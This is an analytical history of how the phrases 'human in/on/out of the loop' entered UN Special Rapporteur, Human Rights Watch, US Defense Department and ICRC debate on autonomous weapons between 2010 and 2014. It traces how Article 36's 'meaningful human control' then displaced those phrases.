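# In, on and out of the loop: how the terms entered UN and Red Cross debate on autonomous weapons, and why "meaningful human control" displaced them

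## The loop categories and the bodies that took them up

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Since about 2010, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over what part a person must keep in such an attack. For the first few years, they framed much of the argument in three phrases from military usage: a human could be "in the loop", "on the loop" (from the US Air Force) or "out of the loop". These phrases entered UN and Red Cross documents between 2010 and 2014. "Meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 put forward in 2013, then displaced them in most diplomatic discussions.

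The loop is the cycle in which any robot senses something, decides how to respond, acts, and then senses again. *Losing Humanity* (2012), published by the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes robots as machines that can sense and act according to their programming. Other writers put "think" between the two. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, said that a robot's thinking is only the processing of "if…, then…" commands. In a weapon, sensing means a radar or camera picks up an object, deciding means software checks the object against set criteria, and acting means firing.

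Officers also speak of a whole fighting force's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which it tries to complete faster than the enemy does. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, used this idea in *Out of the Loop* to argue that a force without fully autonomous weapons will lose the initiative, because combat may become too fast for human operators. Their other reasons for expecting the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting were that a remotely piloted aircraft needs scores of people to run it and stops working if an enemy cuts its communications link. The word "loop" was therefore already tied to an argument that human operators are slow and expensive.

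### Three positions for one gun

Human Rights Watch published its report on 19 November 2012. It sorted robotic weapons by how much a human has to do with what they do:

- **Human in the loop:** robots that can pick targets and use force "only with a human command".
- **Human on the loop:** robots that pick targets and use force themselves, while an operator watches and "can override the robots' actions".
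- **Human out of the loop:** robots that do both "without any human input or interaction".

The Phalanx, or "Sea Whiz", is the American version of the gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that its crew can program it to detect and engage inbound missiles using parameters such as speed and altitude.

With a human in the loop, a gun's radar detects a low, fast object, the software matches it to the parameters, and the gun aims but doesn't fire until an operator gives the command. With a human on the loop, the gun fires as soon as the software makes a match, and the operator can only call it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody can call the gun off, either because nobody is at the console or because the console has no way to do it.

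These arrangements can use the same radar, software criteria and ammunition, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator has fallen asleep, a gun that needs a command does not fire, and the missile may hit the ship, while a gun that needs a veto to stop it fires, possibly at a friendly helicopter. If the human is out of the loop, whether anyone is awake does not affect whether the gun fires.

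People still chose the speed and altitude values and switched the gun on. Taken literally, "without any human input" would therefore describe no weapon, and Schmitt and Thurnher remark that even a fully autonomous system is never entirely free of humans. The sensible reading is that no human input follows activation. The definitions cover only what happens between activation and the shot, not earlier decisions.

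An operator on the loop can override the weapon, but the override may be of little use because there is so little time. If the radar first detects the missile three kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in ten seconds. The operator has only part of that time to notice the alert, judge whether the object really is a missile, and press the override if it is not.

Human Rights Watch wanted states to ban any "fully autonomous weapon", a term in which it included weapons with a human on the loop that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". In support, it quoted Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but had written in 2012 that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

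I think the rule is right about the ten-second case, but it does some damage to the scheme it belongs to.

The definition sets no threshold for "so limited", so the same gun could have a human on the loop against a slow drone and a human out of the loop against a fast missile. The rule also covers only weapons that an operator supervises, so Thurnher's rubber stamp, an operator who approves every attack without looking, still counts as in the loop. The three positions depend on whether a command or a veto exists, while the rule adds a separate criterion, the quality of the human's involvement.

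### The US directive of November 2012

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known by its number as Directive 3000.09, came out on 21 November, two days after the Human Rights Watch report. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The loop terms do not appear in it. It has classes of its own:

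- **Semi-autonomous:** once activated, the weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.
- **Human-supervised autonomous:** the weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- **Autonomous:** once activated, the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

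It is tempting to lay these over the loop terms one for one, and people do. Schmitt and Thurnher matched them that way in a footnote, at the price of writing "fully autonomous" where the directive has only "autonomous". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress, gives much the same match. But the directive places human-supervised weapons inside the autonomous class, as one kind of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch treated a weapon with a human on the loop as something separate, unless the supervision was too thin to count. The ship's gun shows where the two schemes part:

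| How the gun works | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | US directive, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only on the operator's command | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Fires unless the operator stops it; there is time to do so | On the loop | Autonomous, human-supervised |
| Fires unless the operator stops it; there is almost no time | On the loop in form, but fully autonomous under the limited-supervision rule | Autonomous; human-supervised only if the design lets the operator end the engagement before unacceptable damage |
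| Fires and nobody can stop it | Out of the loop, fully autonomous | Autonomous |

Two people could therefore agree to ban "autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether the ban covered the Patriot, a missile-defence system that US forces had operated under human supervision for years.

The semi-autonomous class also includes "fire and forget" missiles. A pilot picks the target, the missile locks on, and after launch it needs no human involvement. The class is usually matched with "in the loop", yet a crew watching a Phalanx may have more power to stop an attack than a pilot has after launching one of these missiles. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire, provided that a human decides which targets or specific groups to engage.

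A weapon's class determines who has to approve it. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary procurement process. The same process applies to human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and do not select humans as targets, and to autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. This review is demanding but is not a ban, and the deputy secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need.

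The Department of Defense set a single standard for all the classes, which is that the design must let the people who command and operate the weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This cannot mean a human in the loop, because the standard also applies to weapons that by definition choose their targets without one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) stated this explicitly in an April 2026 note on the directive. In its primer, the Service explains that this judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It also cites a 2018 US government paper on the word "appropriate", according to which "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context.

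There is a fair case for this, since a level of attention that suits a gun shooting at missiles over open sea would be reckless in a town. But a standard that changes with every weapon and setting gives an outsider little to check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would define it more fully by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. Much of that is what Human Rights Watch had meant by a human on the loop.

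### Who writes the documents, and what a word in them is worth

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to examine one subject. Rapporteurs report to the Council and the UN General Assembly but do not speak for either body or for any government. Philip Alston, then Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote in 2010 that the concerns raised by these technologies had gone "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2013 report by his successor, Christof Heyns, raised many objections and called for national moratoria. A rapporteur can adopt a new term without anyone's permission. Its appearance in a UN report is often enough to bring it into use, but it carries only the rapporteur's own authority and cannot bind a state.

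Human Rights Watch had the same freedom, and its declared aim was a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Its rule about limited supervision serves that aim, because it would stop a manufacturer from escaping the ban by adding an override that nobody could use in time.

A military directive, by contrast, binds officials inside one department, and its classes determine which weapons need senior approval, but other countries don't have to follow it. The department can also rewrite it. When the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original directive, it changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" but kept "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive was influential abroad partly because few states had public policies on the subject. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) identified only two that did, the United States and the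 United Kingdom.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It brings experts together and advises states, but cannot make law for them. A single ICRC volume can contain texts with different kinds of authority. The 2014 report opens with a summary that the ICRC wrote on its own responsibility, continues with talks for which the individual speakers are responsible, and ends with a background paper that does not necessarily give the ICRC's position. The meeting it reports on was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Readers may therefore be able to tell from the summary that someone at the meeting used a phrase, but not which government did.

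States negotiate directly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through protocols that states join separately. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A phrase in an agreed CCW report therefore carries more weight than the same phrase in a rapporteur's report, because every delegation present has accepted it. Consensus also encourages vague language, since delegations can all accept a term that each of them reads differently. A speech or working paper commits only the government that offers it, and a chair's draft commits nobody. Even an agreed report is not law, and new treaty obligations would require a new protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it.

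### Documents and meetings

- **23 August 2010:** Alston's interim report as Special Rapporteur, UN document A/65/321.
- **19 and 21 November 2012:** the Human Rights Watch report and the US directive.
- **2013:** Article 36's memorandum on meaningful human control.
- **May 2013:** Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council.
- **November 2013:** the decision of 117 CCW states to hold a meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Human Rights Watch records.
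- **26–28 March 2014:** the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva, with government experts from 21 states and 13 individual experts.
- **May 2014:** the first CCW meeting of experts, an informal one.
- **2017:** the start of the Group of Governmental Experts, the formal CCW body that replaced the informal meetings.
- **2024–2026:** the group's work on a "rolling text". Its first session of 2026 ended on 6 March with delegations still sharply divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).
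- **November 2026:** the CCW Review Conference, for which the group had been preparing its recommendations.

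## The UN Special Rapporteurs' reports of 2010 and 2013

The loop terms reached the United Nations in August 2010, two years before Human Rights Watch used them to classify weapons. They appeared in Philip Alston's final report to the General Assembly as Special Rapporteur, the *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). The report covers robots last, after the use of mobile phones and satellite images to document abuses and a long complaint about American targeted killings. Alston conceded that anything that "smacks of science fiction" seemed better suited to a novel than to a human rights report.

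### Alston's borrowings from the military

In paragraph 24, Alston described the armed robots then in service. A person still chose the target and fired by remote control, so there was, "in military terminology, a 'man in the loop'", and the decision to kill lay with the operator and the chain of command. His examples were the Predator and Reaper, which the United States and Britain flew in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Israel's Harpy drone.

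Two paragraphs later, Alston wrote that military planners expected machines to answer a perceived threat with lethal force within microseconds or nanoseconds (millionths or billionths of a second). Humans would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring decisions that machines carried out. His footnote cites page 41 of the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), so the term "on the loop" came to the UN from a military plan. The Air Force saw the change as an advantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the plan's claim that aircraft able to act with little human input "will greatly shorten decision time".

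Alston cited the same page again for the planners' warning that unmanned aircraft might become technically able to carry out nuclear strikes before anyone had developed the safeguards, and that the ethical discussion therefore had to take place soon.

Officials, meanwhile, used the older phrase "in the loop" to reassure. Alston cited a British air marshal, Steve Hillier, who saw a lasting need for a human in the loop, and a US Defense Department statement that the final decision to fire would probably not become fully automatic until officials had examined the legal and safety concerns. He contrasted these assurances with the example of two sentry guns.

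From about 2007, Israel mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers every few hundred yards along its border with Gaza. Sensors locate a possible target, and a soldier in a command centre tracks it and shoots. In a planned "closed loop", the system would identify, target and kill with no human intervention. South Korea began testing a gun tower, the SGR-1, in the demilitarised zone in July 2010. Its heat and motion detectors pick up an intruder and alert a distant operator, who decides whether to fire. According to press accounts, the tower could also fire on its own.

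In both places a person made the decision to shoot, so by the test of paragraph 24 each gun had a man in the loop. Alston still cited them as examples of systems with the capacity to "take humans out of the lethal decision-making loop". In paragraph 24 he had described what the crew did, but here he described what the equipment could do, or might soon do. Anyone who wants to ban a class of weapons has to choose whether to judge them by use or by capability. A change of setting could move the Korean gun from in the loop to out of the loop, and an inspector could not detect the change by looking at the tower.

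Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers. He suggested that the group consider, among other questions, whether states should ever permit fully automated lethal force.

### Heyns's continuum and the "wider loop"

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, succeeded Alston and made these weapons the main subject of his annual report to the Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He repeated the call for an expert group and added one for national moratoria on what he named "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs.

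Christof Heyns's 2013 report defines lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) as robotic weapons that, "once activated", choose and attack targets by themselves, with no "further intervention by a human operator". He credited the definition to both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, but the wording is the Department's. The words "once activated" and "further" make clear that the definition concerns human intervention after someone switches the weapon on, which Human Rights Watch's definition did not specify.

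Heyns then placed the loop terms on a scale. The autonomy that a processor gives a robot, he wrote in paragraph 39, is a continuum. At one end is significant human involvement, as with armed drones, where there is "a human in the loop". At the other is full autonomy, as with LARs, where human beings are "out of the loop". (Alston's "man" had become a "human", as in the Human Rights Watch report.)

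Heyns wrote in paragraph 40 that even with LARs, people will have a part in "what may be called the 'wider loop'". They will set the robot's ultimate goals, switch it on and, if necessary, switch it off. The robot will translate the goals into tasks and execute them. His wording suggests that he coined the term, and he gave no source for it. The Netherlands later took up the phrase, which stayed in use longer than the rest of the scheme.

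A commander might send a LAR to destroy tanks in a certain valley for two hours. The commander chooses the kind of target, the place and the period, and can recall the weapon, but the software chooses which tank to hit and when. The commander is therefore in the wider loop but out of the narrow one. Describing the commander only as "out of the loop" would leave out those choices and the ability to recall the weapon.

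Deactivation fits awkwardly on the list because programming and activation come before the attack, while a person may be able to deactivate the weapon during it. That person has a kind of veto, and a veto puts a human on the loop. Heyns may have been distinguishing between cancelling one shot and shutting down the whole weapon, though on a ship's gun the same switch may do both.

The wider loop also matters when assigning responsibility for unlawful killings. Heyns wrote that a robot has no moral agency and so cannot be held responsible if it kills unlawfully. He listed the people who might be held responsible instead: the programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, the military commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the political leaders. Nearly all of them act before the robot selects a target. He doubted whether commanders would understand the programming well enough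 to warrant criminal liability, and he suggested that states might have to assign responsibility in advance as a condition of using the weapon. If none of these people could suitably be held responsible, there would be a "responsibility vacuum".

### How a human on the loop can end up out of it

Heyns introduced the middle position in paragraph 41 under the name "supervised autonomy". The whole paragraph is three sentences long, and most of it is an argument against relying on the position it defines:

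1. A human on the loop monitors the robot and can override its decisions.
2. Robots often make those decisions in nanoseconds, so the power to override may be limited in reality.
3. The supervisor may also have no practical access to the information behind a decision.
4. In such circumstances humans are "de facto out of the loop", and the machines "effectively constitute LARs".

Two hypothetical weapons show what the second step needs to work. In both, the software picks a target in 200 nanoseconds, and the operator needs two seconds to notice the alert and another six to judge the target and press the override. One weapon is a gun that fires a tenth of a second after the software has chosen. The other is a small armed drone that takes 40 seconds to fly to its target and will turn away on command until it arrives.

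| | Gun | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Software picks the target | 200 nanoseconds | 200 nanoseconds |
| Operator notices the alert | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Operator presses the override | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Last moment at which the override works | 0.1 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Result | 7.9 seconds too late | 32 seconds to spare |

A person can use the override in time on the drone but not on the gun, although the software is equally fast in both. An override is useful only if the time between the machine's choice and the harm is longer than the time a person needs to intervene, so the software's speed in nanoseconds is the wrong measure. Heyns's conclusion holds for the gun only because the gun fires immediately.

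His separate point about information is that a lack of it can defeat supervision even when there is plenty of time. Say the drone's software has compared thousands of sensor readings, and the operator's screen shows a box around a vehicle with the words "93% match". Even with the 32 spare seconds, the operator cannot tell whether this is one of the wrong matches. A clear camera picture might help, because the operator could then judge the vehicle without knowing how the software reached its result. The supervisor therefore needs some evidence besides the software's result, but not necessarily an explanation of it.

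An engineer could make the override on the gun usable by having the gun wait eight seconds before firing, but speed is a large part of why armed forces want such weapons. In paragraph 53 Heyns explained that, because warfare has become faster, people are in some respects "the weakest link in the military arsenal", which is why armed forces are taking them "out of the decision-making loop". Autonomous systems react far faster than people, and remote control adds the delay of global communications. He also mentioned the wish to keep operating when an enemy cuts the communication link, an argument that Schmitt and Thurnher were making at about the same time. A state that built in a long enough pause would lose much of the advantage of speed, and it would lose the most in the fastest fights, where a supervisor already has the least chance to intervene.

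Alston had already raised a similar doubt. In paragraph 41 of his 2010 report, he wrote that man-on-the-loop systems raise the concern that engineers are developing technology beyond humans' capacity to supervise effectively. He was concerned about attention as well as speed. He described plans for "swarms", in which one operator would monitor a group of armed aircraft, and cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. Controlling aircraft is a different job from monitoring aircraft that mostly run themselves, so the research supports his concern but doesn't prove it. His conclusion was milder than that of Heyns, who reclassified the weapon. Alston wrote that mistakes would become more likely "unless adequate precautions are taken and built into systems", which implies that better design could make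 supervision work.

This reasoning leaves little of the middle category, "on the loop", in the report that introduces it. Heyns hedged with "may", "often" and "in such circumstances", so some supervised weapons presumably stay on the loop. But almost any modern processor works in nanoseconds, so his first reason, taken at face value, would turn nearly every supervised weapon into a LAR, and he gave no threshold to prevent this. Human Rights Watch had also given no threshold when it treated weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous. Heyns never used "on the loop" again in the report, which from then on treats any weapon without a human deciding as a LAR.

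Heyns recommended that states stop testing, producing, acquiring and using LARs until they had agreed an international framework. He also stated that robots with full lethal autonomy "have not yet been deployed", but his list of systems in use includes the Phalanx, a common defensive gun that navies had been deploying for years. Under paragraph 41, the Phalanx is a LAR if its crew cannot react in time to override it. In that case, either the moratorium covered the Phalanx or the override argument had an exception that Heyns did not write down.

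### The Harpy in the two reports

The two rapporteurs classified the Harpy differently. Alston named it alongside the Predator and Reaper as a weapon with a man in the loop. Heyns called it a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon system that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. He did not mention Alston's classification.

A Reaper's operator picks the target and decides to fire. Heyns described the Harpy as a drone that people launch and that then finds and attacks a radar without anyone making those decisions. The human is therefore out of the loop by Human Rights Watch's definitions. If Heyns had the facts right, Alston was wrong to write that humans chose the targets of all the lethal systems then in existence.

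Alston may have made a mistake. He cited the Air Force plan for the Predator and Reaper but gave no source for the Harpy. He may instead have counted the launch as the human decision. Somebody has to decide to send a Harpy against an enemy's radars, and that person is in what Heyns would call the wider loop. In that case, both classifications can be correct because they describe different decisions. "In the loop" is easily misunderstood when a writer doesn't specify which loop or which decision is meant.

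Heyns stated that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous lethal robots, but a few lines later he listed the Harpy, which detects and attacks radars by itself. The Harpy meets his definition of a LAR, which makes no exception for weapons that target equipment. In an interview with Army Technology, a trade publication, he accepted that existing systems were mostly either not fully autonomous or not intended to be lethal. The interviewer described his definition as covering weapons that select and engage "a human target". That limit would exclude the Harpy, although radars often have crews, but it does not appear in the UN report.

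### Where paragraph 41 came from

Heyns's footnotes do not show that he took the three loop positions from Human Rights Watch, whose report came out five months before his. For his definition of LARs, he cited Human Rights Watch together with the US directive and a British defence ministry paper. For the idea that a robot senses, thinks and acts, he cited Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. A general note at the head of the definitions lists works by Ronald Arkin, Noel Sharkey, and Patrick Lin and colleagues. Paragraphs 40 and 41, on the wider loop and on supervision, have no notes.

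Heyns's wording is nonetheless close to that of Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch described an operator who "can override the robots' actions", and Heyns described a supervisor who "can override the robot's decisions". Heyns also wrote "de facto out of the loop" where Human Rights Watch had written of "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons". Alston's report, which Heyns cited several times, is just as likely a source for other parts, since it included the reference to nanoseconds, the move from "in" to "on" and the doubt about effective supervision. Heyns also cited page 41 of the Air Force plan, where Alston had found "on the loop", but only as evidence of how much money was going into robotic weapons.

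Sarah Knuckey of New York University worked on both UN reports. She did research for Alston's, and for Heyns's she prepared background material and hosted an expert consultation in October 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch published its report. Human Rights Watch also helped to lead the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its public work in London on 23 April 2013. In *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2013), recorded that Heyns had consulted its members, who gave him input on several occasions.

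Heyns therefore knew both earlier reports, and paragraph 41 probably draws on both. The footnotes don't show whether the override argument came from either of them. The loop terms were common in American military writing, and the objection about speed would occur to anyone who compared a processor with a person. The point about information is in neither Alston's paragraph on supervision nor the Human Rights Watch definitions. It may be Heyns's own, or it may have come from one of the consultations.

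### From a label to a moral claim

Heyns's 2013 report uses "out of the loop" to describe the position of humans in paragraph 39 and a military trend in paragraph 53. The phrase then appears in the heading "Taking human decision-making out of the loop", which introduces nine paragraphs, starting at paragraph 89, on whether doing so is permissible. Heyns wrote there that taking humans out of the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop".

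The sentence relies on two meanings of "humanity", the presence of human beings and the quality of being humane. Heyns drew on two legal texts to connect them. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires any combatant "to be commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule of humanitarian law, requires fighters to apply the principle of humanity. Neither text settles whether a human must pick the target, and a commander who launches a LAR arguably does command it even if the software makes that choice. Heyns reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, and that any killing decided by a machine is therefore arbitrary. Heyns himself left the point open in the Army Technology interview, saying that the law does not explicitly require a human in the loop and that lawyers could conclude either that it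 requires none or that its drafters took one for granted.

Christof Heyns's main argument in the 2013 report is that even if lethal autonomous robots (LARs) could obey humanitarian law and saved lives on average, it would still be necessary to ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". He meant the killing of enemy soldiers as much as of civilians. If letting machines decide is wrong, he wrote, no other consideration can justify LARs, however technically competent they are.

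Heyns traced this position to the view that "a human being somewhere" must decide to initiate lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. The word "somewhere" allows for the wider loop, because the commander who activates a LAR has in one sense decided to initiate lethal force. Requiring responsibility for each life is much stricter, since the commander who sent the weapon into the valley for two hours may never learn how many people were in the tanks. But an artillery officer who shells a wood without seeing into it may not know either, and few people would say that the shells had made the decision. Heyns needed to explain how specific the human decision must be, but he did not, and the phrase "out of the loop" fits both readings.

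Heyns also conceded that a moment of deliberation is possible only "in those cases where it may be feasible". A frightened soldier who fires at a movement in a doorway, for example, has not deliberated. Earlier in the report, Heyns discussed the possible advantages of robots at length. Robots typically would not act out of revenge, panic or fear. With no life to protect, a robot can move closer to an unclear figure and hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. If LARs could be made to follow the law better than people do, some lawyers might even find a duty to use them.

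He replied that meeting a minimum standard is not enough. Human soldiers are capable of depravity in war, but some show more compassion than the law demands, and robots "calibrated not to go below" what the law expects of humans would be unable to rise above it. This is a fair reason to value human fighters. The central question is whether it outweighs saving many lives, and people who care chiefly about the number of dead will not accept that any consideration does.

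Heyns was more cautious in his conclusions than in this section. He thought LARs might comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers, and he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy them. He asked for a pause and an expert panel, but not a ban.

### The Human Rights Council debate of 30 May 2013

On 30 May 2013, governments responded in Geneva to Heyns's report on autonomous weapons. Each could speak for up to three minutes, and the morning session also covered Heyns's country visits and a second rapporteur's report on displaced women (UN Geneva, 2013). India used its turn to attack what Heyns had written about killings by its security forces.

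The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave two counts of the speakers: 20 nations in *Consensus* (2013) and "two dozen" in Wareham's report two months later. Twenty is the better figure, because Wareham's list reaches 24 states and groups by including the European Union, naming Pakistan twice (it also spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference), and adding Iraq and Uganda, which spoke instead about executions in Iraq and about displaced people. All five permanent members of the Security Council took part.

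Pakistan wanted a ban and pointed to the CCW protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Britain was the only state to openly oppose a ban, arguing that existing international law was sufficient. Many other states raised concerns and asked for more discussion. The European Union, Austria, France, Britain and the United States thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for it. France and Brazil suggested the CCW, although Brazil also backed a panel under the Council. Heyns answered that both disarmament and human rights bodies should deal with the subject.

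Wareham's report includes transcripts of the statements. They show how little the loop vocabulary had caught on among the people Heyns was addressing:

| Speaker | Words for the human role |
|---|---|
| European Union | "without a human in-the-loop" |
| United States | "human-supervised autonomous mode" |
| Britain | "without human agency" |
| France, through an interpreter | "the role of human beings in the decision to open fire" |
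| Russia, through an interpreter | "delegating a process of decision making from the human being to a machine" |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | "when humans are no longer involved in the final decision" |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | "without meaningful human intervention" |

Only the European Union used a loop term, in passing, when it said that humanitarian law governs weapons that select targets without a human in the loop. Nobody in the transcripts said "on the loop" or "wider loop". The transcripts are imperfect evidence because nine of the statements survive in them only in the UN's English interpretation, and an interpreter could drop or add an idiom. But Austria, Egypt, Germany, Pakistan and others that spoke in English did not use loop terms either. They talked about decisions, responsibility and accountability. UN Geneva's summary omits the European Union's phrase.

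The American delegate, Stephen Townley, pointed out that some existing weapons met the basic definition of an autonomous weapon in Heyns's report. For decades the United States had operated the ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot, air and missile defences that can run in a "human-supervised autonomous mode". Townley used the terms of the US directive to show that autonomous weapons were not entirely new. A moratorium on LARs might have covered these existing systems too.

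Several delegations spoke of LARs and drones together. Cuba referred to "drones, and other lethal autonomous robots", and Iran accused the United States of already using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Britain insisted, as Heyns had, that the two were different, because humans select and engage a drone's targets. The distinction was sound, but it was an awkward basis for a moral claim because it made drones acceptable. In his 2010 report, Alston described the Predator and Reaper as having a man in the loop, and also complained that the US government would not say whom its drones had killed or on what legal basis. Having a human in the loop had not produced the accountability he wanted. In a joint statement in May 2013, two non-governmental organisations asked Heyns what happens when the humans who make these decisions act by immoral and illegal means.

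Campaigners were also using "in the loop" more loosely than their own definition allowed. In a letter of 14 May, Human Rights Watch (2013) told the US government that its directive reaffirmed a policy of always having a human being "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. A Human Rights Watch press release of 28 May likewise said the directive required a human "in-the-loop". The directive contains no such requirement. Heyns was more careful, quoting the directive's actual standard, "appropriate levels of human judgement", and describing the approval procedure as a form of moratorium.

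For the press, though, Heyns reduced his scheme to two positions. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduced the statement he issued on the day of the debate. Heyns said that drones "still have a 'human in the loop'" who decides whether to use lethal force, whereas LARs have onboard computers that decide whom to target. If deployed, LARs "will take humans 'out of the loop'". The statement omits the human on the loop and the wider loop. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* also carried the line about drones, and in the Army Technology interview Heyns called the contrast between drones and LARs the "classical difference".

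Heyns also told the Council that day that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), an Agence France-Presse story. Two days earlier, the campaign had held a briefing for diplomats in the same building. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reports that Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Peter Asaro spoke there of the need for "meaningful human control" over weapons and for human control over each individual strike. Heyns's "in one way or another" was vaguer, and his report does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which he adopted later.

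## Article 36's 2013 memorandum and the case against loop categories

Article 36 published the phrase "meaningful human control" about five weeks before Steve Goose and Peter Asaro used it at the diplomats' briefing of 28 May 2013. The organisation, which works to limit the harm that weapons do, had called in March 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two papers in which it argued for the phrase, one directed against the British government in April 2013 and the other against the loop terms that November.

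### Where the phrase first appeared

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, calls on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It predates by about seven months the 2013 Article 36 memo for CCW delegates that Gizmodo Australia credited with the term in 2016. The web version, *Killer Robots*, posted by Boillot (2013), is dated 19 April. An Article 36 press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gives 23 April, the day of the campaign's London launch.

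The better-informed accounts trace "meaningful human control" to the April paper. They include *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the American analysts Horowitz and Scharre. Heather Roff, who later worked on the concept with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, credits him personally in *Magnifying human confusion*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

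In the phrase "meaningful human control", only the word "meaningful" was new. As UNIDIR points out, a group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force, and the US directive of 2012 uses "human control" in one of its definitions. Article 36 took the words "human control" from a British minister, Lord Astor of Hever, who told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

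Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note describes an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. It says that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would then be "only a small technical step", and that "this would be entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal principles. A minister could approve such an aircraft and still claim to have kept the promise, because somebody would have planned the mission. Article 36 replied that nobody expected a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some of its parameters, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Those parameters belong to what Heyns's 2013 report calls the wider loop.

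The April paper asked for three things before control could count as meaningful, a list that Article 36 later revised:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what effects the weapon will have there.
- **Action:** a human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its results.

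One attack could include several target objects. But control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed a separate, timely look at the target and its surroundings.

### The fire button

When the CCW states met in Geneva on 14 and 15 November 2013, they had to decide whether to take up autonomous weapons. Article 36's memorandum to delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, begins by arguing that no state is likely to defend releasing a weapon with no human control, such as one that could "roam at will", killing people without reporting back.

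That premise was useful because delegates could easily accept it, since someone launches every weapon. Even a government that opposed a ban could agree to it, and would then have to discuss how much control it wanted and of what kind. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

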